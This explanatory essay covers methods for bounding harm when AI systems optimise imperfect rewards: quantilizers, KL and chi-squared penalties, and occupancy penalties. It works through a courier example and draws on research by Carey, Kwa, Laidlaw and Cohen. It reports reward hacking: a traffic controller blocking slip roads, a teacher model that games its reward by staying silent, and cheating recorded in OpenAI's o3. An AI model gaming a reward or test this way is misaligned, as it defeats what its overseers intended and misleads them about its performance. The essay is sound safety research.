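Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method called the *quantilizer* in 2016. Suppose it chooses a complete plan for the day, including what to do if a street is closed:

1. It starts from P(x), the probability that the courier would choose plan x.
2. It ranks the plans by their score under the learned reward.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring plans until they make up a fraction q of the courier's choices.
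4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to P(x).

If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the courier exactly. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that considers only plans the courier might choose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

The bound follows directly. The quantilizer gives each plan it keeps a probability of P(x)/q and every other plan 0 (if a plan straddles the cut-off, it gets less than P(x)/q). So for every plan,

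Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

This is a ratio bound with c = 1/q, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the courier's, whatever the type or size of the harm. With q = 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 a day, and the average harm from disasters is at most 100 units a day. The quantilizer reaches these limits if all the plans that end in disaster are among the top 1%, which may happen when the reward penalises disasters too little.

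A limit of 100 units a day is far better than the million that the unrestrained optimiser loses, but much worse than the courier's 1 unit. Suppose the best plans save 5 units a day. In the worst case, extra disasters add (1/q − 1) units a day to the courier's losses, which is more than the saving when q is below about 1/6. A quantilizer that picks from the best half of the courier's plans could therefore be worth using even in the worst case, while one that picks from the best hundredth might not be.

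*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related criticism. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The scores don't show where that will happen.

### Whole days or single decisions

The quantilizer has to treat the whole day as one choice because small departures from human behaviour can combine. Suppose the courier is due three breaks a day and skips each one independently with a probability of 1 in 100. A courier who skips all three, which happens once in a million days, falls asleep at the wheel and crashes. Skipping breaks raises the learned reward. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes a separate choice about each break, skipping it is exactly the top 1% of what the courier might do, so the quantilizer skips all three and crashes every day. If it chooses whole days, it crashes at most once in 10,000 days. MIRI notes that Taylor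 found this kind of weakness in repeated games.

Ranking every possible plan for a day would be impractical, but a system can draw 100 plans from the base policy and choose the one with the highest score. The chance that a given plan appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance on a single draw, so the same bound holds. The bound applies to each day separately, so over a 10,000-day career the system could cause one disaster on average, compared with 0.01 for the courier. Harms that build up over several days could exceed even that hundredfold increase.

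A quantilizer might also build or hire an ordinary optimiser to do its work. MIRI argues that it won't if this would be bizarre under the base policy. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. These claims are compatible, because the quantilizer delegates to an optimiser at most 1/q times as often as the human would. That limit is reassuring only if people almost never delegate in this way, and handing work to a capable program is becoming common.

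### When no other method can do better

Suppose the developers require average harm to be at most 1/q times the human's, but don't know which plans are harmful. All the harm could come from any single plan, so the system must not choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as the human does. Under that cap, the system scores highest by raising the probability of the best plan to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, so no policy with the same guarantee can score higher.

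*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a lower bound on a quantilizer's true reward depends heavily on assuming that the missing part of the reward is purely harmful. Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the system receives, and an implicit part, which only the demonstrations convey. If the implicit part is never positive and lowers the human's reward by k units on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its explicit reward minus k/q.

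This changes if the implicit part can also be a large benefit. Suppose about once in a million days the courier stops at an accident and saves a life, which is worth 1,000,000 units. On average, these rescues cancel out the courier's disasters, so k is 0. But stopping takes time, so the rescue days drop out of the top 1%, while the fatal shortcuts stay in. The quantilizer could lose 100 units a day to disasters with no rescues to make up for them. Carey proves that if the implicit part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but only bad up to a limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation.

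Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the system controlled a hopping robot and was rewarded for leaning forward, though the true score depended on how far and how long it hopped. In all three tasks, an ordinary optimiser scored well on the given reward but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat it. Plain imitation was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The quantilizers learned by cloning only the best recordings, and the best 1% of Carey's 380 pinball games is about four games, so a shortage of data may partly explain the weaker results.

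### Penalties for moving away

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy. The system maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(Q‖P),

where Q is its own policy, P is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the divergence that imitation training reduces, this one is infinite if the system ever does something the base policy never does.

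To find how much harm a given divergence allows, we can sort days into those with a disaster and those without. Let p be the chance of a disaster under the new policy and ε the courier's chance, one in a million. If the divergence is at most b, then

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ b.

A budget of 1 *nat*, the unit for natural logarithms, allows p to reach about 0.095, which would make disasters 95,000 times as common as with the courier. This stays within the budget because the logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and it counts against the budget only on the 9.5% of days when a disaster happens. With a budget of 13.8 nats, the system could cause a disaster every day.

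The *chi-squared divergence* is stricter because it uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x)²/P(x) − 1.

The same sorting of days gives (p − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≤ χ², so a budget of 99 limits p to about 0.01.

| Limit on the system | Highest possible chance of a disaster in a day | Highest expected cost of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the courier | 1 in a million | 1 unit |
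| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 units |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | About 1 in 100 | About 10,000 units |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | About 9.5 in 100 | About 95,000 units |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | About 38 in 100 | About 380,000 units |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1 = 99, and its KL divergence is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats. Limits set at these values are therefore just large enough to permit the quantilizer, but they also permit much more dangerous policies. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places these methods in a single family of distance measures, with the ordinary maximiser at one end, the quantilizer at the other, and the KL penalty in between.

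The comparison is fairer if the budgets are tightened until each method guarantees at most 1 disaster in 10,000 days. This requires a KL budget of 0.00036 nats and a chi-squared budget of 0.0098. Suppose the objective is minutes saved, which follow a bell curve from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. The quantilizer can save about 27 minutes a day on average, compared with about 1 minute under the chi-squared limit and about 16 seconds under the KL limit.

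These are worst cases, and a penalty often does better than a budget of the same size suggests. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

Q(x) = P(x) exp(U(x)/β)/Z,

where U(x) is the learned return for the day and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If U can vary by at most 4.6β between the worst day and the best, no day becomes more than 100 times as likely. A KL penalty with a bounded reward therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, provided that training finds this policy and the developers don't weaken β to get more reward.

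### When the reward can be wrong by a huge amount

If the reward has no upper limit, the KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an average U as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as we like.

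If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay close to it and still raise the average score by very rarely doing something that scores extremely well. Suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the average by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t) instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, each of these changes increases the average by about 10, with a divergence of about 10 nats. When the extreme scores come from errors in the learned reward, the true reward ends up no better than the base policy's, however high the learned reward goes.

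If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, as long as the true reward has no upper limit. In the formula for the penalised policy, exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the optimiser favours high true rewards exactly as it would if there were no error.

Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward. In their example, the true reward follows a bell curve, and the error is 0 except for middling answers, where it is often larger than the true differences between answers. The error is light-tailed and averages 0 at every level of quality. But the highest learned rewards go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings the true reward back to average.

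They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 answers from a chatbot with the larger one. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence from this search in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a better exploit.

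Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They note that the true reward and the error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, but they don't expect this in practice. The courier's disasters are close to such a case. A disaster has a true reward of −1,000,000 and an error of +999,996, so its learned reward is −4, and a test of the scores' tails would find no problem.

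Limiting the range of the reward prevents heavy tails but can create a similar error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. If the courier's employer caps penalties at 10 units, a fatal collision counts the same as ten misdelivered parcels.

### A definition of reward hacking and a better penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines what developers can guarantee if their reward is only a reasonable stand-in for the true one. It calls a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy.

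One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence everyone else. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But the system that optimised average speed blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

Their theorem limits the damage. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Let Δ be the gain in the true reward over the base policy and Δ̂ the gain in the proxy. Then

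Δ ≥ (Δ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error W. Under the base policy, W has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward.
2. A policy at a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the base can raise the average of W by at most √χ².
3. The proxy's gain is therefore at most rΔ + √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging this gives the theorem.

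If the right-hand side of the theorem is above 0, the policy achieves a higher true reward than the base policy. Developers can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty needs to be larger when the proxy is more weakly correlated with the true reward.

For the courier, the result depends on whether r includes the disasters. If it does, the correlation between the learned and true rewards for a day is only about 0.005, because the rare disasters account for nearly all the variation in the true reward. The theorem then correctly implies that almost no optimisation is safe. But if the recordings contained no disaster, the developers would measure a correlation of 1 and set the penalty to 0.

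The theorem also compares the two policies' *occupancy*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty for language models compares only the choice of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show the difference with a system that gives insulin to simulated patients and tries to save money. It gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The researchers also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but the researchers expected this to change as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

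They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
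| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising without a penalty led to reward hacking in every task. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than the base policy at insulin dosing. Penalising occupancy helped more than changing the penalty's formula did. A KL penalty on the situations reached gave the best result in the pandemic task, −10.24.

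Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best. Developers couldn't identify that strength without the true reward, though Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. The system also can't calculate occupancy exactly, so it relies on estimates from a second network trained to distinguish the system's behaviour from the base policy's. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and they found that strong optimisation could exploit that model too.

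### When the base policy is only an imitation

All the figures for the courier assume that the base policy is the courier's own behaviour. In practice, the base policy is usually a network trained to imitate people, and an optimiser can exploit the network's errors. The imitator in the earlier example drives on the pavement on 1 day in 100, although the courier never does. The KL divergence from the courier to this imitator is only about 0.01. If driving on the pavement saves time, an optimiser with a budget of 1 nat can do it on about 36 days in 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it every day, because those days are the imitator's top 1%.

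More generally, Cohen and colleagues state that the optimiser and the human can both be as close as we like to the imitator while the KL divergence from the optimiser to the human is infinite.

Their main theorem shows that a very careful imitator has this problem too. It concerns an ideal learner that uses the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as snow on a public holiday. The argument runs as follows:

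1. Take any program that predicts the courier well. Another program behaves identically until E happens, then does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, which is what it takes to describe E, the reward and the target score, plus a small constant.
3. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. No recording made before E can change this ratio, because until then the two programs make the same predictions.
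4. When E happens, the imitator has to give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An optimiser can switch to that behaviour for a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits.

The required divergence from human behaviour doesn't depend on how well the courier behaved or how long the optimiser continues. If Δ is 30 bits, the divergence is about 21 nats, incurred only once. If developers allow an average of 0.01 nats per decision, and the system makes 100 decisions a day, its unused allowance could reach 21 nats in three weeks.

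Recording more human behaviour barely helps. With more recordings, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem holds even if there is no hostile agent inside the imitator, because the optimiser can exploit the imitator's uncertainty about what people would do after an unprecedented event.

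The danger also depends on the behaviour that earns nearly the highest reward being harmful, as it would be if the system could take control of its own reward, and on the system being capable enough to find that behaviour. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model.

### The silent teacher

The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text, as both the base policy and part of the environment. The system being trained played a teacher, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and another program rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers built the system so that its total KL divergence from the base policy couldn't exceed a fixed budget over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

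With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher also tended towards silence but sustained it less reliably.

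When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

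The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an optimiser can push a real language model into a simple behaviour, in this case silence, that then continues with little further penalty. But the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

It is also only indirect evidence that the imitation was at fault. A budget of 20 nats lets a system always do something that its base policy does once in 485 million conversations, so the budget would be a loose constraint even if the base policy imitated humans perfectly. For the 10-nat teacher, Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." That is very plausible, but they didn't measure how often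 real teachers do this.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Their proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true model of the courier stays among its leading models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the courier does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(optimiser‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(optimiser‖courier).

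Any system within a given budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the courier. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, which would choose no plan more than 1/q times as often as the courier. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the imitator is uncertain whether the courier would ever drive on the pavement, it gives that action no probability, so the optimiser can't give it any either.

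This fixes the base policy but doesn't tighten the KL limit. A system within 1 nat of the real courier could still cause a disaster on 9.5 days in 100. The remedy works best for things the courier never does, since they stay impossible at any KL budget.

Limiting unfamiliar behaviour also makes the system less useful, because it rules out good surprises along with bad ones. People often want a machine to do something they can't do themselves, such as find a cure for malaria, and they could recognise success even if some of the steps were unlike anything a person would try. When the imitator is very unsure, there may be no permitted action, so the system has to stop or ask. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for a system that is moderately better than people and not catastrophic. The objection is weakest for work like the courier's, where more good days of a familiar kind would be a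 large improvement.

A related difficulty arises when the machine can't work the way people do. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a Sudoku that a person and a machine can both solve, but by different methods. A machine that imitates the person's method usually gets the puzzle wrong. If the imitating machine succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most 1% of the time. Lowering q enough to solve the puzzle would remove most of the protection.

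### What the base policy has to be like

Every bound here multiplies or adds to the base policy's own risk, so it is useful only if we know that this risk is small. Recordings can't establish that, because even 10,000 recorded days without a disaster would let us be 95% confident only that the daily chance is below about 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a chance that high to 3%. The courier's figure of one in a million would have to come from a much larger group of drivers, and it would apply only if the system works in the same conditions as they do.

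*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. For language models, the usual answer is a network trained on an enormous amount of human text. That text includes the work of careless and malicious people, so even a tight limit on distance from the network only keeps the system's behaviour close to that of whatever mixture of people the network predicts in a given situation.

It's hard to say how much current training relies on these penalties. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that developers trained every cutting-edge language model with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base, and they repeated this in the version published in 2025. The claim doesn't show how strong the penalties were, and it may not hold for models released since. In their own experiment, they couldn't get a constant penalty per token to work. Once the system found a strategy with a high enough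 reward, the penalty made no difference, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the system from learning at all.

Some training methods also limit how far the policy moves in each update, but this is a much weaker safeguard than limiting its total distance from the base policy. If each update can at most double the chance of a disaster, 20 updates can multiply it by about a million.

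Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. They note that this success also depends on the course of training, which may never reach the policies that exploit the penalty's weaknesses. A more capable optimiser would be more likely to find those policies. The cheating that METR recorded in OpenAI's o3 suggests that training can already find some exploits. If OpenAI trained o3 with a KL penalty, the penalty wasn't enough to prevent the cheating.
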